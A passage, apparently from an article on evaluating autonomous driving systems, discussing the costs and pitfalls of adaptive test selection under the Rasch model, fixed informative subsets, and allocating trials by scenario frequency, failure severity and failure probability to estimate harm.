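The savings don't account for calibration, which requires running many systems on all the items first. Balkır and colleagues estimate that their method's savings exceed the work of calibration after about 70 model evaluations on a data set. A comparison of ten cars would not reach that number, although a simulator used to test every software update might. On a physical track, changing the scenario after each run also takes time and staff, so testers would have to choose scenarios in batches.

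### Averages and harm in adaptive tests

Raw average pass rates no longer compare systems fairly when each system gets different tests by design. Adaptive selection under the Rasch model picks scenarios where a system's estimated chance of passing is closest to even. With a large enough supply of scenarios, an excellent system and a mediocre one would both pass about half their trials. A latent-trait model can correct for this because the choice of scenarios depends only on recorded results. To publish a fair average as well, the evaluator can run every system on a common set of anchor scenarios and report the pass rates on that set.

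Another option is to choose a small informative set once and give it to every system. Spagliardi and colleagues report savings of 80% to 92% for such sets on three of their six tests, and 99.8% on AIR-Bench. However, the chosen items may not suit new kinds of system. When Balkır and colleagues used fixed sets to rank three models from unfamiliar developers, the order was perfect in five of nine comparisons and roughly reversed in two, with no warning sign in the results. Adaptive selection did much better in those two cases.

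The most informative scenarios for ranking may also matter little for harm. System P from the earlier example fails 0.1% of cut-ins and 30% of night-pedestrian runs. With equal discriminations, a pedestrian run gives 210 times as much information about its score as a cut-in run, so an adaptive test would hardly ever choose a cut-in. To estimate expected harm as precisely as possible, the evaluator should instead divide the trials in proportion to

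f × c × √(p × (1 − p))

where f is how often the scenario occurs, c the severity of a failure and p the probability of one. If cut-ins make up 99% of encounters and a pedestrian failure counts ten times as much, cut-ins should get about 41% of the trials.

Liu and colleagues use a similar principle to choose dangerous moments in their traffic simulation. They multiply how often another driver makes each manoeuvre by the chance that it causes a crash, and make manoeuvres with a high product more common. Their competency test has to show that a car can handle a whole range of situations. In it, they place test cases more densely where the risk is higher, because they assume that passing a hard case gives less information about the cases around it. Neither method is designed to separate similar systems. An evaluator who needs both a ranking and an estimate of harm should divide the test budget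 between the two before the first run.
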